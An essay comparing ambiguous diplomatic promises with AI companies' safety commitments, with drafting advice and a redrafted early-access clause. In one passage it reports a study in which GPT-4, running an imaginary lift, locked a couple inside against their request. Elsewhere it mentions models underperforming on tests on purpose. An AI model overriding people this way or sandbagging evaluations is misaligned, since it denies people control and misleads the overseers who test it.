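The diplomats had argued about the missing word before the vote, so they knew what they were leaving open. A demand for complete withdrawal would have lost the support of Israel and probably the United States, while explicit permission to keep some of the land would have lost the support of the Arab states and the Soviet Union. All fifteen members of the Council voted for the ambiguous text.

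The strongest argument for the ambiguity is that the parties later used the resolution to make peace. Egypt and Israel negotiated on the basis of it, and under their 1979 treaty Israel returned all of Sinai. Jordan and Israel made peace in 1994. These governments could settle their own borders once each had something to offer, without rearguing the general principle of exchanging land for peace. If the Council had insisted on clarity in 1967, there might have been no agreed principle to start from.

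The ambiguity also did serious harm. The two readings have survived for more than half a century in the West Bank and the Golan Heights, and each side can say it respects the resolution. Delay helped Israel, which held the land and built settlements while the argument continued. The Palestinians, who had the most at stake in the West Bank and Gaza, had no part in the bargain. The Council referred to them only indirectly, in a phrase about "the refugee problem".

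Constructive ambiguity is therefore easier to defend when everyone who will rely on the text knows about the gap and has some way to fill it later. Hussein knew that he and McMahon disagreed about Aleppo and Beirut and chose to postpone the question, but he had no warning of a disagreement over Palestine.

AI companies and governments had a good argument for loose pledges in 2023. They did not yet know which safety tests worked, and fewer companies might have signed if the pledges had required exact methods. Officials could also build on a loose pledge, and companies' voluntary frameworks did help shape SB 53. But negotiators know which words they left loose, while the public usually hears only the announcement.

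### Scoring the White House pledges

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on the eight commitments of 2023, using only what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was 52%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

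A company that scored zero may still have had security measures but kept them confidential, which is more understandable for security than for most other subjects. The pledges also did not specify how much was enough, so the researchers had to write a detailed rubric, and a company with a low score could object to the rubric as well as to the result. The researchers recommend making commitments more specific in future agreements and having companies disclose, in a form others can verify, how they meet each one.

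The companies' promise to reward outsiders who found flaws in their systems, usually through a bug bounty, shows how little could count as compliance. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* included comments a year after the pledges from Zach Stein-Perlman, who assesses the companies' safety work. He thought the wording was so loose that a company could exclude many kinds of model problem from its bounty and still "arguably" comply. The programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model ignore its restrictions. Yet the same article treats OpenAI's exclusion of problems with its models as a failure to meet the commitment, so even critics had trouble telling weak compliance from a breach.

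The companies did not always follow the clearer terms either. The pledges mentioned testing whether a model could copy itself, but according to Transformer, Microsoft and Meta did not appear to do this. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber abilities, which could be a precursor to self-copying. The specific wording made it possible to see what was missing but did not ensure that the companies ran the test.

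### Five premises about Palestine

Bad drafting explains the dispute over Palestine only if five things are true: the words had two readings, those readings produced the dispute, clearer words were available, both sides would have accepted them, and someone would then have acted differently.

The letters can be read in two ways on Palestine, although one reading is much stronger. McMahon could have settled the matter by naming the sanjak of Jerusalem or the River Jordan.

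It is less certain that the two readings caused the dispute. The Allies had already assigned Britain the mandate when Young reinterpreted "districts", so Britain wanted to keep Palestine before it had this argument for denying that it had promised it. Without the word "districts", the government could still have argued from the French condition and Palestine's religious importance. The wording made the dispute longer and harder to settle, but Britain's conflicting aims would have caused a dispute anyway.

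Both sides might have accepted some clearer wordings but not others. London would probably have stopped McMahon from promising Palestine by name, because the de Bunsen committee wanted special negotiations about it. Hussein might have rejected a letter that excluded Palestine by name. But he agreed to postpone the question of Aleppo and Beirut, so he might also have accepted a sentence that left Palestine for later talks. That sentence would have given him a weaker promise but a more accurate idea of what he was getting.

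The last premise is that a clearer promise would have changed what people did. Damascus provides the nearest thing to a test.

### Damascus, July 1920

McMahon put Damascus on the Arab side of his line, since he excluded only land west of its district. Under the Sykes–Picot Agreement, France also accepted an Arab state there, though in a zone of French influence. In November 1918, Britain and France jointly declared that they wanted national governments whose authority came from the free choice of the people.

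By then Faisal was running an Arab administration in Damascus, which Arab and British imperial forces had taken from the Ottomans in October. Britain withdrew its troops from Syria late in 1919. In March 1920 a congress in the city declared Syria independent, with Faisal as king. In April Britain and its allies assigned the mandate for Syria to France at the San Remo conference. A French army defeated a much weaker Arab force at Maysalun on 24 July and occupied Damascus the next day. The French then expelled Faisal, and Britain did not intervene.

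Nobody could defend this by arguing about the meaning of "districts", because Damascus was on the Arab side under either reading. The test is still imperfect because the French condition applied to the city too. McMahon had told Grey that he added the condition in case France claimed the four towns, so Britain could answer that it had never promised Damascus against French wishes. That answer is weaker after 1916, when France agreed that an Arab state could include the city. France's zone of influence gave it a privileged position there, but not permission to overthrow the government.

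Britain's better defence is that France took the city and Britain could not easily have stopped it. Britain would have had to risk a breach with its main ally while the two governments were still settling the peace with Germany and dividing the Ottoman lands. Better drafting in 1915 would not have removed that difficulty. If McMahon had left out the French condition, his letter would still not have bound France, and Britain would have had the same reasons for staying out in 1920, though it would have been breaking a clearer promise.

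Clearer words could still have changed what Hussein did. If McMahon had written that Arab rule in Damascus would depend on French consent, Hussein could have asked for a French guarantee, demanded more from Britain in return for the revolt, or decided not to revolt. In an analysis for the Cabinet in May 1917, William Ormsby-Gore wrote that French plans for Syria seemed inconsistent with the pledges to Hussein. He thought it was time to inform France of the pledges in detail and to tell Hussein who would rule Damascus.

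The promise still had some value after the city fell. The official who had called the French condition a sheet anchor expected the government to make "a sort of amende", or compensation, by sending Faisal to Mesopotamia. Britain made Faisal king of Iraq in 1921.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic was fairly clear about the central promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In 2023 the company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which Anthropic submitted to the British government, described this as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

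The policy had two important qualifications. Anthropic could revise it with its board's approval, if it published the new text before the changes took effect. The policy also made an exception for dangerous behaviour by competitors. Williams and Freund explain that in 2023 this covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection and so created a serious risk.

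On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and dropped the promise to pause. The new version separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing level 3 protections as its own commitment, but stronger security, designed to prevent theft by states, became a recommendation that it "cannot commit to following" alone. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it could lower if competitors did not match it, and now starts from a lower standard that it will raise if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

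In exchange, Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. It also promised a public list of safety goals that it calls "not hard commitments". The company has kept revising its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, cover), which reached version 3.4 on 8 July.

### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. Under the old thresholds, he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required a pause that could badly damage the company and, in his view, would have done the public little good. He does not think this pressure led the company to make any unreasonable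 decisions, but he wanted to remove it before the stakes rose.

He also thought Anthropic could not meet the higher standards in time. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the thresholds within two years. Protecting the models against state-backed hackers by then would probably have meant stopping development, perhaps for years. Staff had worked hard towards the level 3 goals because they seemed achievable, but the level 4 goals were so daunting that planning for them lost focus.

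Karnofsky's third argument is that a company may be unable for a long time to show either that its models are safe or that they are dangerous. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity" in its announcement and gives biology as the example. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but longer studies have not shown that it is high. Clearer wording could not remove this doubt, because the doubt is about the models. Karnofsky expects that if one company paused under these conditions, governments would think it was raising a false alarm and some competitors would see an opportunity.

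These are good reasons to doubt that the old promise would have worked. The argument about pressure is especially strong, because it applies to any firm threshold that a company measures for itself. But outside measurement would also relieve the pressure, and it would keep the consequence. Karnofsky also believes that such a policy would not lead any leading company to slow down significantly on its own. OpenAI's partial pause over Astra six months later is some evidence against him, but it was short, and OpenAI attributed part of it to the Hugging Face break-in.

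### The critics' replies

Few of the critics wanted Anthropic to keep the promise merely because it had made it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought the company was right to abandon it. He objected that Anthropic had benefited from the promise before breaking it. He said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

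Mowshowitz takes a similar view in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thanks the company for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word, but argues that people had relied on the promise and that breaking it makes later agreements between companies and governments harder. Williams and Freund were also worried at first, partly because other companies might copy the weaker commitments without copying the new reports. They became more positive because they think an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not have kept.

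Mowshowitz also quotes an old exchange in which someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. After the revision, Hubinger defended this reply by explaining that he had meant the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. Habryka answered that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time.

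Both men have a point, because they are talking about different parts of the promise. Anthropic was clear about what would trigger a pause, at least for the levels it had defined. But "commit" could mean either that the company had given up the choice or that it was announcing its present policy. The right to revise the text was public, which supports the second meaning. Yet if the word meant only that, the promise to pause was much weaker than Anthropic's description of it to the British government suggested. Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

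Anthropic could have worded its promise more clearly by putting the exception next to it instead of in a footnote. METR had suggested in 2023 that companies state openly when they would continue despite the danger. Clearer wording would probably not have made Anthropic more willing to pause, since its objections concerned costs, competitors and weak evidence, but it could have affected the people who trusted the promise. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader wrote that many people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this but that he had seen surprisingly few specific examples.

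Karnofsky also expected companies to find it easier to be honest in Risk Reports once a bad finding no longer required a pause. The early evidence is mixed. In version 3.0, Anthropic set its threshold for automated research at a doubling of the pace of AI progress. But it included its doubts about whether AI had already sped up its own work that much only in the private version of its August report. Anthropic no longer faced a mandatory pause, so something else must have made it cautious about what it published.

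## Drafting practices that reduce later disputes

A drafter can make sure that the people who rely on a promise know what they are getting, even though clearer wording would not have kept France out of Damascus and probably would not have made Anthropic willing to pause. Several drafting practices help, and each addresses a failure in the letters or in a recent AI commitment. Each also has a drawback, so few promises need all of them.

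Arms control offers the most precisely worded precedents. The United States and Russia signed New START in 2010 to limit their long-range nuclear weapons, and neither trusted the other to interpret an unclear phrase generously. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and California's SB 53 are more loosely worded, but they deal with AI directly.

### Say whether the most valuable item is in or out

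McMahon never mentioned Palestine in his letters, and people have argued for a century about what his silence implied. Before anyone signs, each side should list what it would most regret losing. The drafter can then state whether the promise includes each item, excludes it or leaves it for later talks.

The White House pledges of July 2023 had a similar gap. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, point out that the companies disagreed about publishing model weights, which lets anyone download a model and alter it. Meta had published some of its most advanced models, while most of the others were reluctant. The companies promised to release weights "only when intended", but did not explain how they would decide. They could easily have added a sentence stating that each company would decide for itself, so that the public would know what the pledges left out.

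In New START the equivalent subject was missile defence, which Russia wanted to restrain and the United States did not. The negotiators addressed it explicitly. Under the *New START Treaty*, interceptors did not count as ballistic missiles, and neither side could convert ballistic missile launchers to hold interceptors or interceptor launchers to hold ballistic missiles. The preamble acknowledged a link between offensive and defensive weapons, but no article limited the number of interceptors. Russia disliked this result, but the text made it clear before Russia signed.

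The usual argument for deliberate vagueness is that naming an unsettled item may show the parties that they have no agreement. Postponing the item by name is easier, because the recipient learns about the gap and nobody has to fill it yet.

### Define terms and use them consistently

McMahon called six places "districts" in one sentence, and only one reading of the word suited all six. AI companies use words differently from one another. Most of the frameworks that METR compared have a threshold for help with biological weapons, but they differ on who is being helped, so two companies could both announce that a model does not help novices and mean different people. OpenAI's "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Microsoft's example of a "medium-skilled" person is someone with a science or engineering education. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, refers to someone with only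 introductory experience of biology.

OpenAI's definition compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so the baseline does not rise as AI improves. Other companies could copy this fixed baseline.

The New START negotiators put their definitions in a protocol and specified when each new weapon became subject to the treaty. A land-based missile became subject to it when it first left the production facility, and a silo when workers first installed and closed its door. The inspection rules were even more detailed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentions that inspectors could bring flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape". Google and its critics could have avoided their argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro with a similar rule for when a model becomes public, such as "a model is public from the first day anyone outside the company can use it".

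The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the EU Code that covers the most advanced models, including its glossary. The glossary defines even "including", which introduces a minimum and not a complete list. It defines "appropriate", the word that makes the Paris Call so hard to apply, as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. This leaves room for judgment, but a company could hardly call a choice appropriate merely because it was cheap. An "independent external" evaluator must have no financial dependence on the company, though people can still disagree about whether a firm that earns a tenth of its income from one developer is financially dependent on that developer.

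Exact definitions can also be inaccurate or become outdated. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017) explains that the treaty counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry many more. The two governments accepted a number they knew was too low because it was simple to check.

The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 computing operations may become outdated. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter expected about 5 to 15 companies to fall under it, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. Someone therefore needs the power to update such definitions. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covered. According to the California State Assembly, legislators replaced this power with a yearly report to the legislature recommending changes.

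### Write triggers as conditions, with worked examples

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes a simple trigger: if a model has capability X, the company delays it until safeguards Y are in place. A commitment needs to specify both the capability and the safeguards in detail. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework defined dangerous capability levels but left the company to choose the safeguards for each level case by case.

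OpenAI could have prevented its dispute with the Midas Project by adding one example under its table: "A model is High in cybersecurity, staff use it at large scale, and tests cannot show whether it has long-range autonomy. Safeguards against misalignment are required." It could also have written "are not required". Readers would have known what to expect in either case, and someone at OpenAI would have had to notice the question to answer it. Borderline examples like this are the most useful because few people disagree about the easy ones.

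Companies also want to know which tests show that a model has met the condition. Painter (2025), METR's policy director, reports in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that they often ask METR for specific tests to represent each capability. Karnofsky explains that such tests are hard to provide. For biological weapons, the ideal experiment would test whether ordinary people could make and release one with a model's help, but nobody can run it. Researchers can substitute a harmless organism, but such studies are slow and expensive, so companies mostly use quick tests that are easier than the real task. A model that fails an easy test probably lacks the capability, but passing doesn't establish that the model has it.

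Tests also become outdated as models improve. METR designed a set of AI research tasks to take human experts eight hours. By early 2025, Painter said, models did roughly as well on them as the experts had done in their first two hours. A trigger that depends on one test can therefore stop working while the promise is still in force. A safer promise makes the capability itself the condition, lists the current tests in an annex that the parties update, and states what happens when the tests are inconclusive.

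Karnofsky suggests a buffer, so that the duty begins when a model comes close to the capability, and the EU Code requires a safety margin for the same reason. A buffer will sometimes make a company adopt safeguards that its model did not need. The Code's signatories must also define at least one risk level that their model has not yet reached, and outline the safeguards that each level would need. OpenAI had not outlined safeguards for its Critical level when Astra reached it.

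### Give each exception a decision-maker, a date and a notice duty

McMahon did not tell Hussein who would decide how much of Syria the French condition excluded, or when. A drafter who needs an exception should name the person who decides whether it applies, fix the date for measuring the facts, and promise to notify the recipient.

A broad exception can still have a strict procedure. The United States or Russia could leave New START if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests", wording that could cover almost anything. But it had to notify the other government, explain which events it meant and wait three months.

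The drafters of the EU Code also tightened the grounds for an exception. According to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, the first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", and "sufficient" could have meant almost anything. In the final version, qualified outside evaluators must test a model unless one of two exceptions applies. One is for a model that the company shows is at least as safe as an earlier reference model, by comparing the ways each could cause harm, their test scores and any known differences between them.

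The second exception is for a company that cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. It must also account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the exception in its report to the AI Office. The company still judges who is qualified, but the AI Office can check whether it searched.

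Painter wants similar detail in the clauses that let a company continue past a threshold because the world is already in danger. In METR's original proposal, the company would have to notify the authorities, argue for government action, and tell its staff and the public that the risk was now real. Painter asks what would count as arguing for government action. A company might think a blog post was enough, while a regulator might expect a formal warning with evidence.

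Notice has limits, because an explanation can reveal the secret that the exception protects. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of California's SB 53, requires a company to explain its redactions only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". The company is the first to judge how much explanation those concerns permit.

### Disclose other promises that may conflict

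Hussein did not know that Britain was arranging to discuss the same land with France. A drafter should list the other promises that could limit a new one. If one of them is secret, the drafter can at least disclose that it exists and what it might affect.

In Article XIII of New START, the United States and Russia promised not to take on international obligations that would conflict with the treaty and agreed to consult about any ambiguity. They exempted existing cooperation with other countries, which protected the American supply of Trident missiles to Britain, so Russia knew about the most important conflicting arrangement when it signed.

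An AI company's promises to different parties can conflict. It may have promised one government an early look at a model and another government secrecy about it, or promised a customer a launch date that leaves no time for testing. Two promises on the same subject can also conflict. OpenAI's announcement of its four assessors would have been clearer if it had mentioned Altman's pledge of employee-like access as well as the weaker White House accord.

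Some disclosures would break a confidence or weaken a negotiator's position. McMahon could not have described the French claims, because he did not know their extent. But the Foreign Office could have told him to write that Britain and France were about to discuss the future of Syria, and Hussein would then have known to ask about it.

### Keep one text and name its interpreter

Britain and Hussein never agreed on an authoritative text in either language. The EU Code is official only in English, and the Future of Life Institute labels its versions in other languages as AI-generated translations. The Code's written commitments take precedence over its diagrams, according to notes under the diagrams. New START had two originals, in English and Russian, with equal authority. This treats both sides equally, but neither version prevails if they differ.

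Summarizing a commitment can easily create a second version of it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that a company may skip outside testing if it cannot secure evaluators after "reasonable efforts". That summary is fair, but it omits the 20-day public call.

An AI company can publish each promise at a fixed address with a version number, and state there that speeches and press releases do not change it. A company could abuse this by letting its chief executive promise freely and then using the text to disown those promises, so it should also agree to add any stronger public promise to the text, or retract that promise, within a short time. The company can still keep some details secret, as the New START governments did when they published the treaty but withheld the coordinates and diagrams of their bases.

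Even a single text needs someone to interpret it. New START set up a Bilateral Consultative Commission, which had to meet at least twice a year, according to the nuclear security nonprofit NTI. The two governments had agreed to exchange telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight, but had not fixed how much. Their delegations settled the amount in Geneva in February 2012, in an agreement published by the US Department of Defense. The commission could also agree on technical changes to the protocol without a formal amendment.

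Either government could ask the commission to consider a new kind of weapon, but the commission had no casting vote, so nothing happened if the two governments disagreed. In 2018 Russia announced a nuclear-powered torpedo and a nuclear-powered cruise missile that fitted none of the treaty's categories, and both stayed outside its limits.

Both governments halted the meetings during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia later rejected American efforts to restart them. In February 2023, Russia suspended the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine, although the treaty provided for withdrawal but not suspension. The *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) also cites problems with how parts of the treaty had worked. New START expired on 5 February 2026.

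No drafting could have prevented this, but the definitions remained useful. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes American reports that found Russia in breach of the treaty but not engaged in large-scale activity above its limits. According to one report, Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit "by a small number" during parts of 2024. The remaining doubt concerned a few warheads, whereas the delegates of 1939 could not agree whether McMahon's pledge covered a whole country.

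According to the European Commission, the companies that signed the EU Code belong to a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that is meant to keep the Code's application consistent. Anthropic has its own officers resolve ambiguities, which is faster but lets the drafter interpret its own words. A panel that neither side controls would be fairer to recipients, provided it has a deadline for its decisions.

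The parties also need a default rule for interpreting unclear words until the panel decides. Signatories of the Code accept that they should interpret every commitment in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. Alternatively, the text could say that unclear words count against their drafter. Neither rule settles every case. For example, one reading may give evaluators more access while the other better protects the model from theft, and both serve safety. A company may also reasonably fear that outsiders will misread a technical promise and hold it to their misreading.

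### Ask the recipient and other readers what it means

Pilots repeat an air traffic controller's instructions so that the controller can catch mistakes. The recipient of a promise can likewise restate it before signing. Hussein partly did this in November 1915, when he wrote that he was keeping his claim to Aleppo and Beirut, and McMahon learned within weeks that they disagreed. Neither man restated the terms for the land south of Damascus.

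Asking the recipient to restate a promise works badly if they repeat the drafter's words. If Hussein had written that he accepted the loss of land west of the *wilaya* of Damascus, McMahon would have noticed nothing wrong. Listing particular cases, such as "Jerusalem is inside the limits", works better. An institute that expects access to a model could describe what it thinks its staff will receive on the first day.

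A published safety framework has no single recipient, but a company can test a draft on many readers. In *Interpreting Contracts via Surveys and Experiments* (2017), American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Lior Strahilevitz proposed that courts survey a large sample of people on what disputed words mean and adopt the majority's answer. They tried this on five real cases and argued that surveys can also show which of several wordings is clearest.

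Surveys are probably more useful to a drafter than to a judge, because a judge would be uncomfortable basing a decision on a 60–40 split, while a drafter would have an excellent reason to rewrite the sentence. A small sample can be enough. If 30 of 100 randomly chosen readers choose the unintended meaning, the margin of error is about nine points either way, so the sentence clearly needs work.

AI models make such tests much cheaper. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) studied the plain-language rules that developers use to guide their models. It used 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, to measure how much a panel of models disagreed about whether a rule had been followed. It measured disagreement as entropy, which on a yes-or-no question ranges from zero when all the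 models agree to 1 bit when they split evenly. A nine-to-one split has an entropy of about 0.47 bits.

The researchers significantly reduced the disagreement in two ways. They revised the ambiguous rules, or they left a rule unchanged and told the judges how to interpret it, which is close to naming a default reading.

He and colleagues also show how a test case can reveal a reading no drafter intended. They gave GPT-4 control of an imaginary lift during an epidemic, along with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let people come to harm. When a couple asked to go to the lobby despite a lockdown, the model shut the doors and kept them inside for their own safety.

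Models trained on similar text may all miss the same ambiguity, so their agreement on a reading does not prove that the parties intended it. A panel of English readers in 1915 might all have taken "districts" to mean surroundings and missed the problem with *wilaya*. Drafters should therefore test every language version and include people who will rely on the promise. Testing takes time and may leak a confidential draft. It also makes it harder for negotiators to pretend they didn't notice a second meaning when they signed.

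### Make changes prospective, dated and explained

In 1922, Churchill presented a new reading of McMahon's letter as the one the government had always held. A drafter who changes a commitment honestly says when and why it changed, and remains bound by any obligations it already had. Signatories of the EU Code must add a changelog to every update of their frameworks, with a version number, a date, and an explanation of what changed and why. They must give the AI Office the new text within five business days of approving it. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its case for the model's safety, it must complete a new risk assessment before putting the changed model on the market.

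SB 53's 30-day rule is weaker, because a new version may be in use for a month before the public sees it. The rule covers only a "material modification", and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the statute does not define this term.

OpenAI's plan to clarify its table of safeguards could cause a dispute over what counts as a material change. OpenAI could say that the new wording states what it had always meant. The Midas Project could call the change material because, on its reading, the new wording would remove an existing duty. A workable definition would treat an edit as material if it changes what the company must do for any real or plausible model.

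A fixed waiting period can be harmful when a company discovers that one of its safeguards does not work. The drafter can avoid this by letting changes that strengthen protections take effect at once and applying the waiting period only to changes that weaken them.

Recipients also need to know whether the drafter can withdraw from a commitment altogether. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies may withdraw their signatures from the Code at any time, and the AI Office will review it at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any new version. The public therefore cannot count on any signatory to stay, though companies also don't have to accept terms they did not sign.

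### A promise of early access, redrafted

Suppose an AI company promises a public testing institute "early access to major models before release". A redraft could replace each part of this phrase and add the missing clauses.

| Original wording | Redraft |
|---|---|
| "major models" | The first model after signing, and any later model that scores over two points more than the strongest model the Institute has tested, on any test in Annex A, or that has a new ability listed in Annex B. If the results leave doubt, the model counts. |
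| "before release" | Release is the first day on which anyone outside the company, except its contracted testers, can use the model. The promise also covers internal use. Access must start by the day on which more than 50 employees can use the model. |
| "early" | At least 20 business days before release. If the company then improves the model by more than two points on any test in Annex A, the 20 days start again. |
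| "access" | The Institute receives the version customers will use and the version with the fewest safeguards, both with the model's written reasoning. The 20 days start when it has both. |
| No exceptions | The head of security may shorten the period to five business days if attackers are already exploiting a flaw that the new model fixes. The company tells the Institute that day and publishes its reasons within 30 days. |
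| Nothing about results | The Institute's findings do not by themselves delay a release. The Institute may publish them 30 business days after sending them to the company. |
| Nothing about disputes | Each side picks one member of a panel, and those two pick a third. The panel decides unclear points within five business days. Until then, the reading that gives the Institute more access applies. |
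| Nothing about changes or other promises | The published English text is authoritative. A change that reduces access takes effect 60 days after the company publishes it with reasons, and only for models the Institute has not yet received. Annex C lists other agreements that may limit access. |

Several of these terms have precedents. The EU Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods, and provides for access to the version with the fewest safeguards. When outsiders test models already on the market, the Code lets companies delay the findings for at most 30 business days. DLA Piper explains that SB 53 requires a company's framework to address catastrophic risk from internal use. Ee and O’Brien asked whether outside experts would test the final version or only an earlier one under the White House pledges, and the rule that restarts the clock resolves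 that question.

Before signing, the Institute would restate the agreement by predicting the result in a few likely disputes.

| Dispute | Under the original | Under the redraft |
|---|---|---|
| The company calls an update minor | Unclear, because "major" has no test | Depends on the gain since the last model the Institute tested |
| 400 employees use a model for three months before launch | The company can say it has released nothing | Access was due by the day the 51st employee could use it |
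| Access starts three business days before launch | Arguably "early", and certainly before release | Breach |
| The Institute receives only the finished version, with its safeguards on | Arguably enough, since it has "access" | Breach |

The definition of a minor update needs the most work. Suppose the strongest model the Institute has tested scored 60 on one test, and the company then issues three updates that score 61, 62 and 63. Under the original promise, the company could call each update minor because it gains only one point over the one before. Under the redraft, the third update counts because it scores three points above the last model the Institute tested. The second gains exactly two points, but if repeated runs of the test vary by a point, its true gain may be larger, so the default makes it count too. The third would then be compared with 62. The first doesn't count unless it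 has a new ability from Annex B or its results are also in doubt, so the company doesn't have to wait four weeks for every small repair.

If the company gives access three days before launch, it cannot rely on the exception, because even that requires five business days. In the safeguards dispute, likewise, the 20 days have not begun, and the Institute does not have to argue about what "access" means.

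### What the redraft leaves open

The limit of 50 employees is based on the assumption that people do most of the work with a model. Ten employees could run thousands of AI agents with the model and stay below the limit. The parties could measure computing power instead, but that would be harder for the Institute to check.

Annex A will also stop working as scores approach the maximum. If the strongest tested model scores 99 out of 100, no later model can beat it by more than two points on that test. The parties would have to replace the test before then, and they may disagree about the replacement. A model might also score lower than it could, either because the testers used it badly or because it underperformed on purpose. The redraft does not specify how hard the company must try to get the model's best score.

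The agreement's only penalty for a breach is publicity. The Institute cannot stop a dangerous model, though the redraft at least makes that clear. The Institute would also need enough staff to use its 20 days, and the company cannot promise that it will have them.

A company might refuse the redraft for good reasons. Twenty business days is about four weeks, so a company that releases a stronger model every month would nearly always have a model waiting while competitors launched theirs. The version with the fewest safeguards would be valuable to thieves, and storing it in more places would increase the risk of a leak. The panel could also decide a technical question wrongly.

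California's SB 53 gives companies another reason to prefer the original wording. If a large developer put the redraft in its safety framework, the state's Attorney General could prove a breach by counting days. Under the original, the company's lawyers could dispute what "early" means. The law may therefore encourage companies to write vague promises.

The Institute could offer to test the unprotected version on the company's premises to reduce the risk of theft, or accept ten business days for models that add no ability listed in Annex B. Ten guaranteed days would probably be more useful to the Institute than "early access", because it could schedule staff and tests around them.
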